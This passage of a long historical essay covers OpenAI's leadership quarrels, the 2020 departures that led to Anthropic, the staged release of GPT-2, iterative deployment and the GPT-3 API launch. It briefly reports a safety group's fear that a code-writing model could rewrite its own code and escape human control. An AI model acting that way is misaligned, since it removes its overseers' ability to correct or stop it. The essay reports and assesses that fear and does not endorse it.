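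The next fight was over whether Brockman could join the GPT project. He wanted to join after Alec Radford's early work on language models, but Dario Amodei, by then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with Radford, and she offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that executives were using his preferences in their own quarrel. Altman and Brockman gave in.

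This fight was about who would work on the company's most promising research, and Amodei won it. Hagey and Jin report no safety argument on either side. People at OpenAI called his circle "the pandas" because he was fond of the animal. Friendships and family ties are part of Hagey's case because they made it hard to separate a disagreement over policy from loyalty to a friend. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, sat on OpenAI's board.

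### Credit, rank and the reviews of March 2020

Amodei had a good claim to recognition. In 2017 he had written a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute," arguing that machine intelligence was largely a matter of scale, and Long credits it with pushing OpenAI toward large language models. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss matters such as the company's Charter, to which Amodei had contributed more than Brockman. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry when he learned that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

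The following year Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 he emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on."

This email is the best single piece of evidence for Hagey's reading because it is dated, went to the board, and treats publicity as something for executives to bargain over. The promise not to disparage other people's projects suggests that Amodei had been doing so, and Big Technology independently reports that he sometimes did. OpenAI finished the staged release of GPT-2 that same month, yet the terms Hagey and Jin describe cover Amodei's rank, publicity and manners, and none covers who would decide on releases.

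The truce lasted a few months. Altman then called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard this from another senior executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The siblings began shouting at him. Only the board could overrule Altman, so the quarrel over who was talking to its members was also about control of the company.

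By March 2020 Altman was asking the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power and inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. He had shown the review to Altman, who called it "tough but fair." She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

Hagey and Jin do not explain what the processes were for. Brockman was complaining about safety procedure if they governed how the company tested or shared its models, but not if they governed hiring or management. Without that detail, it is hard to tell whether the two sides were fighting about safety that spring, three months before the API launch.

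### The departures of late 2020

Toward the end of 2020 a group formed around Dario Amodei to start a company, and Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations with their lawyers. Hagey and Jin report that Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario answered that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

A year earlier, Amodei had settled for reporting to Altman. Reporting to the board would have made the head of research independent of the chief executive and let him take objections to the directors without Altman's permission. He had reason to want this, since the conference-room scene suggests that Altman regarded criticism sent to the board as plotting. The change would not by itself have given Amodei a veto over products. As Hagey and Jin tell it, he did not ask for changes to the GPT-3 API or the Microsoft agreement, or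 for a new rule on releases.

In his last weeks he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and addresses AGI's wider dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Big Technology mentions a memo on "M" and "P" companies, evidently the same one. It adds that some colleagues found such documents inspiring while others found them heavy-handed.

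Hagey and Jin do not specify whether the percentages referred to staff, spending or something else. Even so, the memo is probably the clearest statement of what Amodei wanted when he left. He did not oppose commercialisation outright, since he put the market's share at a quarter, but he wanted sales to be the smaller part of the company's work.

Roose gives the most detailed account of the exit, and the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) retold it in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Seven people used a secret Slack group to plan which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they needed. They code-named the talks with OpenAI "The Divorce," so the phrase Hao uses as a chapter's theme came from the participants. The two sides argued over how many employees could leave, how long the companies would refrain from recruiting each other's staff, whether those leaving could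 take internal research, and whether either side could criticise the other in public.

Amodei announced the departures at a staff meeting in December. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy chief, had just typed that he loved everyone when the seven who were leaving lost their connection. OpenAI cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. OpenAI's public notice of December 29 is far friendlier. It quotes Amodei thanking Altman and telling colleagues that both sides shared the goal of safe AGI, and in it Altman says he looks forward to years of collaboration. Because the two sides had negotiated over the right to criticise, these courtesies are weak evidence of what either man thought.

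### The competing reasons

| Account | Reason for the departures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey and Jin | Concern about safety, mixed with quarrels over power, credit and trust | Interviews at both companies, the 2019 email, Amodei's memo |
| Hao, in *Gods and Demons* | Disagreement over how seriously to take an AI catastrophe, sharpened by Altman's conduct over the Microsoft deal | Interviews, emails and internal documents |
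| OpenAI, December 2020 | A new project, probably with less product development and more research | What the leavers had told the company |
| The leavers, in Big Technology and other named interviews | Leaders they could not trust, and a different view of how to build and release AI | Their own recollections |

The company's explanation is the blandest, but it fits Amodei's memo, which also called for more research and fewer products. It also fits what the Amodeis said at first. *Anthropic AI*, a set of notes by the researcher Andy Matuschak, quotes Daniela Amodei saying in March 2022 that the group "really just wanted the opportunity" to work together on a focused research bet. But the notes also quote an early press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment.

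The public explanation from those who left later became more personal. In a July 2023 interview, Dario Amodei discussed the concerns about OpenAI that had led him to start Anthropic, and Fortune (2023) summed up his motive as wanting to build a more trusted model. By 2025 he was blaming the leaders' insincerity, and he told Big Technology that anyone who works for a dishonest person is "just contributing to something bad." In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust. He may have felt freer to speak as the years passed, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic were also direct rivals.

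In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei denied that his group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal ("False") or because it disliked commercialisation ("That's not true"). He pointed out that his team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and that he had been involved in selling it. He said the real issue was how to do these things in a way that was cautious and honest and that built trust, so that safety was more than something a company talked about "because it helps with recruiting."

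On its face, this rules out the simplest version of Hao's story, that the commercialisation of GPT-3 drove the group out, which I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* also gives. But Amodei has an interest in denying it. By 2025 Anthropic, which he runs, had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and he could hardly tell investors that he had left OpenAI because it took a large company's money and sold its models.

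His denial also leaves open the possibility that he had no objection to taking Microsoft's money but objected strongly to the terms. In the same answer he conceded that there had been many questions about exactly how to do the deal. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, reports that in his own notes he identified protecting "merge and assist," the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it, as his top safety demand in the negotiation.

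Roose contradicts him more directly. In Long's summary, Amodei disliked the decision to commercialise OpenAI and saw it as a betrayal of the founding promise to work without needing a financial return. He also thought Altman was a two-faced manipulator and Brockman was power-hungry and reckless. Roose's account comes from unnamed sources and internal messages, while Amodei's denial is on the record. The memo helps to reconcile the two accounts, because if Amodei wanted a company to be one-quarter commercial, he could have built a product willingly and still been dismayed as the commercial share grew.

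### A safety dispute or a personal one

Almost none of the incidents that Hagey and Jin link together concerns the release of a model. The house argument was about publicity, the firings were about staff, and the fight over Brockman was about who did the research. The 2018 promises, the 2019 email and the 2020 reviews were about authority and conduct. The plan to sell AGI touched on access, but nobody had built AGI. *The Optimist* does cover a dispute over safety approvals for GPT-4, but that happened after Amodei's group had left OpenAI.

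This is Hagey's best argument against explaining the quarrel by commercial pressure. Amodei first thought of resigning in 2017, when OpenAI had neither a product nor a Microsoft investment, and a few months later he made staying conditional on Altman's promise. He objected to Brockman from then until his last conversation with Altman at the end of 2020. The quarrel was already three years old when customers first used the API, so the API cannot have caused it.

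Roose's reporting describes quarrels about access to a real model. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman which customers had approval, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) reports that the company also considered giving West access, and Long includes that episode among those that eroded Amodei's trust. Amodei's complaint about the lists was that Altman had hidden names from him, and he does not seem to have argued that any particular customer was dangerous.

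The incident also shows the limits of Amodei's authority. He led the GPT-3 project and had between 50% and 60% of OpenAI's computing power for it, according to Big Technology, but he had to ask the chief executive who was using the model. He told the newsletter that decisions such as when to release a model "are not things that you control just by training the models."

Whether a quarrel over who could be trusted to make decisions counts as a safety dispute depends partly on what Amodei thought those decisions were about. According to Hao, Amodei's fear of catastrophe made Altman's evasiveness a safety matter. Clark told Big Technology that Amodei assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who assumed this could not help worrying about safety. On that view, Amodei didn't need a dangerous release to justify leaving, because he was thinking about later models.

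Some people at OpenAI concluded instead that Amodei's talk of safety was a way to take control of the company. His demands only partly support that suspicion. He asked for rules that would bind any leader, himself included, as someone who mainly wanted safeguards would, but he also asked for power. The merge and assist promise would have bound whoever ran OpenAI, and could have obliged him to give up his own research. In the negotiations he also insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future takeover of OpenAI, the likeliest way of carrying out the promise. But in his final conversation with Altman he asked for a better reporting line for himself and said he could not work with a particular colleague. Hagey and Jin report no request for an independent safety committee or for a procedure that would have outlasted him.

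Amodei's faction was not alone in distrusting Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever also compiled memos on alleged deceptions by Altman. Sutskever had backed the plan to sell AGI, was one of the two men Amodei had wanted kept from power in 2018, and stayed when Amodei left. Because the two were so often on opposite sides, their shared judgment makes it more likely that Altman's conduct was a real problem, and less likely that Amodei invented one to cover his ambition. It does not show that Amodei would have made different decisions about releases.

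Anthropic's later conduct is a partial check on that, since Amodei's group controlled its own releases there. Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access to its models through an API, which is how OpenAI began selling GPT-3. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic." That is a fair reply to the claim that the group left because it opposed commerce, which Amodei also denies. The timing of releases is harder to judge. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT, but Big Technology attributes the company's different path to Amodei's decision to sell to businesses rather than consumers, which he thought would also push Anthropic to build better models.

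## OpenAI's own account: gradual release as a way to learn about safety

Hao and Hagey both describe quarrels between people who wanted to release models and people who were more wary, though they disagree about the cause. OpenAI rejects the idea that release and caution are opposites. It calls its practice iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and learning about safety from how people use them. If OpenAI is right, the staff who shipped the models were doing safety work too.

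### The argument

The fullest statement of this view is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, the weaker systems before it would teach little about it, and the best a company could do would be to practise by treating each new model with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. If so, each model resembles the next, and the problems people find in this year's model are a guide to next year's.

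The argument also depends on developers being unable to foresee every way that people will use or abuse a language model, since it can do almost anything with text. Theory and laboratory tests reveal some of the problems, and real use reveals others. Those surprises are less harmful if models are released while they are still weak. A company that kept everything secret until its models were very powerful would meet all the surprises at once. Gradual release also gives the public time to adapt.

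OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." It applied this view to the release of ChatGPT, which it called a Rorschach test for the field because people who expected a sudden jump in progress saw a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. But OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits, and says it might then limit the model to trusted users or test it only in secure settings.

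### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2020

The 2025 post came more than two years after ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have worked out this justification afterwards. The June 2020 API announcement is a better guide to what the company thought before it had a successful product. In it, OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology, and gave this as its reason for starting with a private beta.

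In a set of questions and answers last updated that September, OpenAI explained why it was selling a product. The first reason it gave was that commercial products were one way to fund its mission. It added that deploying powerful AI safely "will be hard to get right," and that working with early customers would show what went wrong and help it release later systems safely. OpenAI was therefore making the learning argument within months of its first sale.

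OpenAI also chose an API partly because it would let the company respond to misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains that a developer that publishes a model can only choose whether to release it, even though the same model can help a novelist and a spammer. Through an API, the developer can allow one use and refuse another, and revise its rules as it learns. OpenAI worried most about open-ended applications, which let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt.

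### What OpenAI said it had learned by 2022

In March 2022, after almost two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI published an account of what it had learned, written mostly by policy and safety staff. The company claimed that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

Before the API launched, OpenAI's staff had paid most attention to influence operations, in which governments or political groups might use a model to spread disinformation. OpenAI therefore built its first rules and detection tools around dangers such as misleading political content and, for Codex, malicious software. It later stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for other purposes. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies. The staff had either not foreseen such uses or not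 expected them to be so common.

Real use also changed OpenAI's view of disinformation. Its limits on the length of GPT-3's output made little difference to rule-breaking, and it came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

Academic tests did not measure these problems well. Some covered only one kind of bias, others grouped many harms together as "toxicity," and some used multiple-choice questions although customers wanted the model to write. OpenAI developed its own measures, along with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or erotic content. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data of later models. This is the best evidence for iterative deployment in the post, because experience with one model changed how the company built the next.

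OpenAI also admitted failures. It had initially thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had not filtered toxic training data as aggressively as it might have. It had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Its internal studies of the models' social effects had often "raised more questions than answers."

These admissions make the post more credible, but it offers little evidence. OpenAI's only figure on misuse was "hundreds of actors," and it said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics that year. A small trial with outside testers might also have revealed the medical spam, so the lessons support limited release better than wide release.

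A company can also learn only from misuse that it notices. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. He had no access to GPT-3, so a doctoral student ran his prompts. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. According to Shevlane, Porr chose to end the experiment after about two weeks, and OpenAI had not intervened. Nothing in the text revealed the deception, which depended on where Porr published the posts and what he left out. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read.

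In its 2022 post, OpenAI said that safety and profit sometimes conflict. It gave InstructGPT as a case where they went together, but warned that more powerful systems will often take longer to test and that the delay will mean lost sales. A product can also benefit customers while harming everyone else. Fully automated copywriting, for example, could help the people who publish it but make online information worse. OpenAI promised to invest in safety and policy research even at a commercial cost, but it named no launch that it had postponed.

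### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had already tried a slower kind of gradual release in 2019, before it had a product to sell. When it announced GPT-2 that February, it published a small version of the model, a technical paper and some code, but held back the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

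| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Google researchers had just described a related system that might write long articles |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face, an AI company, and the makers of a similar model called Grover held back their own largest versions |
| August 20 | 774 million | Two students at Brown University published a copy of the full model two days later |
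| November 5 | 1.5 billion, the full model | Salesforce, a software company, had published a slightly larger model in September |

Safety and policy staff had a large part in the decision. Amodei, Clark and Brundage all signed the announcement, and Shevlane concluded that the policy team played a leading role. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him how the worry spread. During 2018 staff experimented with the model and asked one another whether they had built "deep fakes for text." Some urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections in November. Around the new year Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples he posted to colleagues alarmed more of them.

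Cameron and another member of the policy team said the decision was partly symbolic, as well as a response to the risk of misuse. Like the staff who spoke to Hao, they wanted to set a precedent because they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They also wanted OpenAI to speak before Google did. When Google's researchers mentioned in January 2019 that their new system might generate "realistic, long articles," Cameron expected Google to publish in the usual way, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the debate first.

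Shevlane's interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, soon after the events, and they match what OpenAI published at the time. But his sources were describing their own team and may have overstated its importance. The staff who favored waiting also had an easier case to make than their successors would, because OpenAI had no customers in early 2019, so delay lost it goodwill among researchers but no sales.

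Withholding the full GPT-2 model lost OpenAI considerable goodwill. Many researchers objected that journalists had tried it before scientists could. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Others thought that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because its methods were already well known.

The last objection was partly right. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full model and planned to publish it. Clark and some of GPT-2's creators called him to explain the dangers, but he was still inclined to go ahead. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 would do little harm, but argued that AI developers needed to learn to be patient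 before they built something worse. Leahy's copy was also much weaker than the original.

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their copy. Its reported scores were slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than those of the next size down. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan thought a frugal team could have done it for under $10,000. Google's cloud computing team helped several such projects, and Gokaslan said GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's chips.

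OpenAI's secrecy encouraged some of the copying. The students had first wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access, and the Grover team built its own model after finding that the limited access OpenAI offered would not support its research. OpenAI did share the larger versions with four partner groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. But Shevlane argues that wider access for researchers would have made the policy stronger. He judges the policy a partial success because it kept a comparable model out of the hands of malicious users for roughly four to seven months.

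### What staff concluded about GPT-2

OpenAI used the time to gather evidence, though the policy team felt it had too little. Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April 2019 that "we are nowhere near where we need to be" in research on the risks. Staff watched forums where people had previously organized disinformation or harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that some users had talked about misusing GPT-2, but that they showed little technical skill and the talk had declined by May. Staff could observe amateurs much better than they could observe governments, several of which had experimented with the model.

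The partners' results were mixed. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. This made the company "generally more cautious," although it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. Cornell's November results gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the smaller version's 6.72, which made staff more willing to release the full model. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

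In the November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. The Middlebury work had shown that the feared misuse was possible, so the decision rested on the lack of strong evidence that it was happening and on how little the last increase in model size seemed to add. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

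Staff had therefore spread the release over nearly nine months instead of publishing the full model immediately, set the size of each step and arranged the outside research. It is less clear whether they could have prevented the final step. In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the full model within a few months. Neither did, so it is unknown how bad the evidence would have had to be to stop the release.

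Another weakness of publishing a model in stages is that no stage can be undone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example from 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model, and someone leaked it within 12 days. An API avoids this problem, and one member of OpenAI's policy team described the GPT-3 API to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2."

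### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

In the 2025 post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the outdated view. It said it had first held the model back because it expected AGI to come suddenly, and so treated existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune report, quotes his objections. Brundage wrote that the release was gradual, with lessons shared at each step, that it foreshadowed iterative deployment, and that "none of it" depended on expecting a sudden jump.

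The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the motive. In its February announcement, OpenAI listed harms that people could already cause with GPT-2, such as spam and fake news. Shevlane's interviewees did have stronger future systems in mind, which partly supports OpenAI's description of the episode as practice. But Cameron expected rapid and continuing progress, which is a good reason to prepare early even for someone who doesn't expect a sudden jump.

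Brundage's account also simplifies events a little. In February 2019 OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, without promising to publish larger versions. It first used the term "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance, but by November OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan."

He also said that GPT-2's launch was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy, but this overlooks a difference that matters to safety staff. Both approaches involve learning in steps, but in 2019 the company held back a finished model while it studied weaker versions. Under iterative deployment as OpenAI now describes it, the company releases its current system and applies the lessons to the next one, which doesn't require delaying a model that is ready.

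OpenAI has since changed "didn't release the model" to "initially didn't release the model." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the earlier wording in his post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The change corrects the suggestion that OpenAI never released GPT-2, but it leaves the disputed explanation in place.

Brundage cared about this history because of its implications for later models. He argued that if GPT-2 counts as a case of excessive caution, staff who want to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping." GPT-2 did prove fairly harmless. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of its class for about $20. He linked to an essay by Clark, who had moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the episode to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about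 the future but wrong about the timing. But nobody knew in February 2019 how GPT-2 would turn out, and Mowshowitz points out that the purpose of a gradual release is to find out.

### What the argument leaves open

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. GPT-3 fits this approach poorly, because it was a very large step up from GPT-2 and OpenAI sold access to it within two weeks of publishing the paper.

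Releasing a model also has effects beyond what the company learns from it. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of investment in AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. These effects would have occurred whether AI progress was sudden or gradual, and they made it harder for anyone to slow down. He thinks iterative deployment works only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop." OpenAI's 2022 post covers how to restrict customers and filter data, but gives no condition under which the company would withhold a model.

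The argument also does not establish who made the decisions, because safety staff can learn a great deal from a model that somebody else chose to release. The API announcement lists Brockman, Murati and Peter Welinder as authors, while policy and safety staff wrote most of the account of its lessons 21 months later. Bylines are weak evidence of authority, but these fit Amodei's complaint that people above him controlled the release strategy for GPT-3. The lessons do not show OpenAI's motive either, because a company that released its models mainly for the money would have learned the same things about medical spam.

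## The GPT-3 API: who built it, who wanted to sell it and who objected

GPT-3 was the first model OpenAI sold, so it was the first real test of how much safety staff could affect a commercial release. In Hao's account, they objected and lost. Most people who have described the episode did so after ChatGPT, when they knew what GPT-3 had led to. Shevlane is an exception. He interviewed OpenAI staff between 2019 and 2021 and was writing up his thesis in early 2022, so neither ChatGPT's fame nor a public feud with Anthropic could have influenced what his interviewees told him. But he gives them pseudonyms, so readers cannot tell how close each was to the decisions.

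### A research tool that became a product

Cameron, the senior staff member whose GPT-2 samples had alarmed his colleagues, told Shevlane that the API began around early January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Staff had earlier put GPT-2 on the company's Slack as a chatbot, and had noticed that they learned more about a large model when more colleagues could play with it. An API would let anyone in the company send text to GPT-3. Cameron did not think it had started as a commercial project, but people soon realized that it might be good enough to sell. The Microsoft agreement, he said, gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money," and earning something would also help the relationship with Microsoft.

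Altman's email to staff about Hao's profile supports this chronology. He already referred to a planned API when he wrote it in February 2020, so the research tool had become a plan for a public product within about two months, and three months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Anyone who objected would have been arguing against a tool that already worked and that colleagues found useful, which is harder to stop than a proposal. This may be one reason why no account describes a single meeting at which OpenAI decided to go into business.

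Both camps contributed to the GPT-3 API. Amodei's group built the model, and Murati led the rollout. Shevlane describes the research project and the product as the concerns of different parts of OpenAI. But Mann, who later left with Amodei, had demonstrated the technology to Microsoft and moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems.

### A deliberately dull paper

While some staff prepared to sell GPT-3, the researchers who had trained it were trying to attract less attention. Cameron said that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed the paper because of concerns about AGI.

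Shevlane explains that many people who fear AGI think researchers may learn how to build it before they learn how to make it safe, so they dislike publishing anything that helps others build faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided in 2018 to publish less of its own work, largely for that reason. Cameron did not claim that OpenAI's delay achieved much. He said it lasted months and "doesn't really count." It was also stressful, because another laboratory might have published first.

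The researchers also tried to make the paper boring. Cameron said they had thought the responsible course was to release "just a really big, dull paper," full of graphs and analysis from several disciplines. They discussed the model's weaknesses at length and gave little prominence to samples of its writing, which would have been the easiest way for a layperson to see what it could do. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post after briefing journalists, but it published no post about the GPT-3 paper, which the researchers announced on Twitter.

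Safety was probably not the only motive. Many researchers had accused OpenAI of using GPT-2 to frighten reporters and impress investors, and a quiet paper avoided a repeat of those accusations. Delaying the paper also kept useful information from competitors while OpenAI built its product. Cameron's explanation is still believable, because a company that cared only about sales would hardly have made its new model look dull.

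"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reported that people generally could not tell the model's fake news articles from real ones. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 partly over fears of fake news, yet it opened the much stronger GPT-3 to selected customers about two weeks after the paper came out.

### The surge of July 2020

The API undid the researchers' efforts to keep GPT-3 quiet. Shevlane found that worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" in 2020 peaked in the week of July 19 to 25, nearly two months after the paper came out. He also downloaded about 63,000 tweets that mentioned the model between July 12 and 22. They rose from almost none at the start of that period to about 900 every three hours around July 20, or roughly 3,000 counting retweets. He warns against relying too heavily on the exact tweet counts, because Twitter did not disclose whether it had given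 him every relevant tweet.

Early API users caused the surge by posting what they had made. The posts that drew the most reaction showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. In 2020, GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country, but few people in China use Google and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

OpenAI was still letting in only selected users at this point. This gave the company a good deal of control over who could misuse the model, but did little to limit how many people heard about it. Someone worried about spam or disinformation could be fairly satisfied with a private beta, but anyone who feared that GPT-3 would lead rival laboratories to build larger models had much more reason to object, since a few hundred enthusiastic customers could advertise it to the whole industry.

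Amodei also promoted GPT-3. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he had been fairly restrained about GPT-2 but spoke enthusiastically about GPT-3 to the New York Times, saying "it has this emergent quality." He was evidently proud of the model, though he may have disagreed with how OpenAI was selling it.

### What the safety group objected to

Hao covers the launch in the sixth chapter of her book. According to SuperSummary's outline of that chapter, the safety group thought the API was especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and a program that could do that might one day rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway and mostly overruled the group's later requests for tighter controls.

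This fear sounds odd when applied to GPT-3. The model returned text to customers, who decided what to do with it, and it could not reach the files that defined it. Somebody would have had to connect a far more capable model to its own training system for the feared scenario to happen. The group was probably thinking about later models, and about a company getting used to selling each one as soon as it worked. The people who worried about code had still noticed an important ability. It also excited the public in July, and OpenAI built a separate product, Codex, on it a year later.

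Hao also reports a complaint that Altman had treated both the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 as settled while letting dissenters believe they had a real say, until it was too late to change anything. She writes that several people, including Amodei, took their concerns about his conduct to individual board members.

Shevlane does not report an internal fight over the API. He notes that the researchers who left in late 2020 had not publicly criticized OpenAI, and that onlookers had inferred a conflict between commerce and safety, usually citing the API. So when he wrote, the claim that the API drove the group out was a guess by outsiders, though Hao later cited inside sources for it.

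| Point | Shevlane, on the API's origins | Hao |
|---|---|---|
| The Microsoft deal gave OpenAI a reason to earn money | Yes, a "slight" one | Yes, a strong one |
| Some staff wanted GPT-3 to spread more slowly because of AGI | Yes, so they delayed the paper and made it dull | Yes, and Amodei wanted to hold back the model as well |
| The safety group objected to launching the API | Reported only as something outsiders inferred | Yes |
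| The group feared the model's ability to write code | Not reported | Yes |
| The group sought tighter controls after the launch and mostly failed | Not reported | Yes |
| Altman let dissenters think they could still change the outcome | Not reported | Yes |

The first two points are fairly secure because two researchers established them separately, one of them before the outcome was known. The last four depend on Hao's account, and they are the basis for saying that one side lost, not just that the two sides had different outlooks.

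Shevlane's silence on those points doesn't refute them, since a policy specialist talking to a visiting academic might know little about quarrels among executives or prefer not to discuss them. Other accounts only partly support Hao. Hagey and Jin's article, which To Vima (2026) republished, covers the executives' disputes of early 2020 in detail without mentioning one about the API. Amodei denies that his group left because it disliked commercialization. Roose does describe a quarrel about the API, over the list of customers that Altman allegedly hid from Amodei. Jack Clark told Big Technology that he and his colleagues spent half their time "trying to convince other people of views that we held," which suggests frequent argument, though he did not say what about.

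The group most likely objected more to how soon and on what terms OpenAI was selling GPT-3, and to having so little say, than to selling a model at all. That would fit Amodei's denial and most of what Hao reports. If so, the June launch was probably less of a turning point for the people involved than it later seemed to outsiders.

### The September license

OpenAI announced on September 22, 2020 that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Musk, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, responded to reports that the license was exclusive by tweeting that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. His remark caused some concern at Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from his later lawsuit and found notes from a meeting that October, in which Microsoft executives discussed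 the impression that their company was "effectively owning" OpenAI and Nadella said they should think about Musk's point of view.

The same documents show that OpenAI had agreed to let Microsoft sell its work before anyone had trained GPT-3. The 2019 investment gave Microsoft a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to provide its cloud computing. OpenAI may have negotiated the details in 2020, but safety staff who opposed the September license would have had to reopen a contract with the company that supplied the computers.

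Microsoft also had power over OpenAI's structure. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors who had contributed most of the money would have to approve "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto. During the investment negotiations, Amodei had insisted that Microsoft should not be able to block a merger with a safer competitor. But the memo lists no right to decide when OpenAI released a model. Microsoft's influence over releases came from the license and from OpenAI's need for more money.

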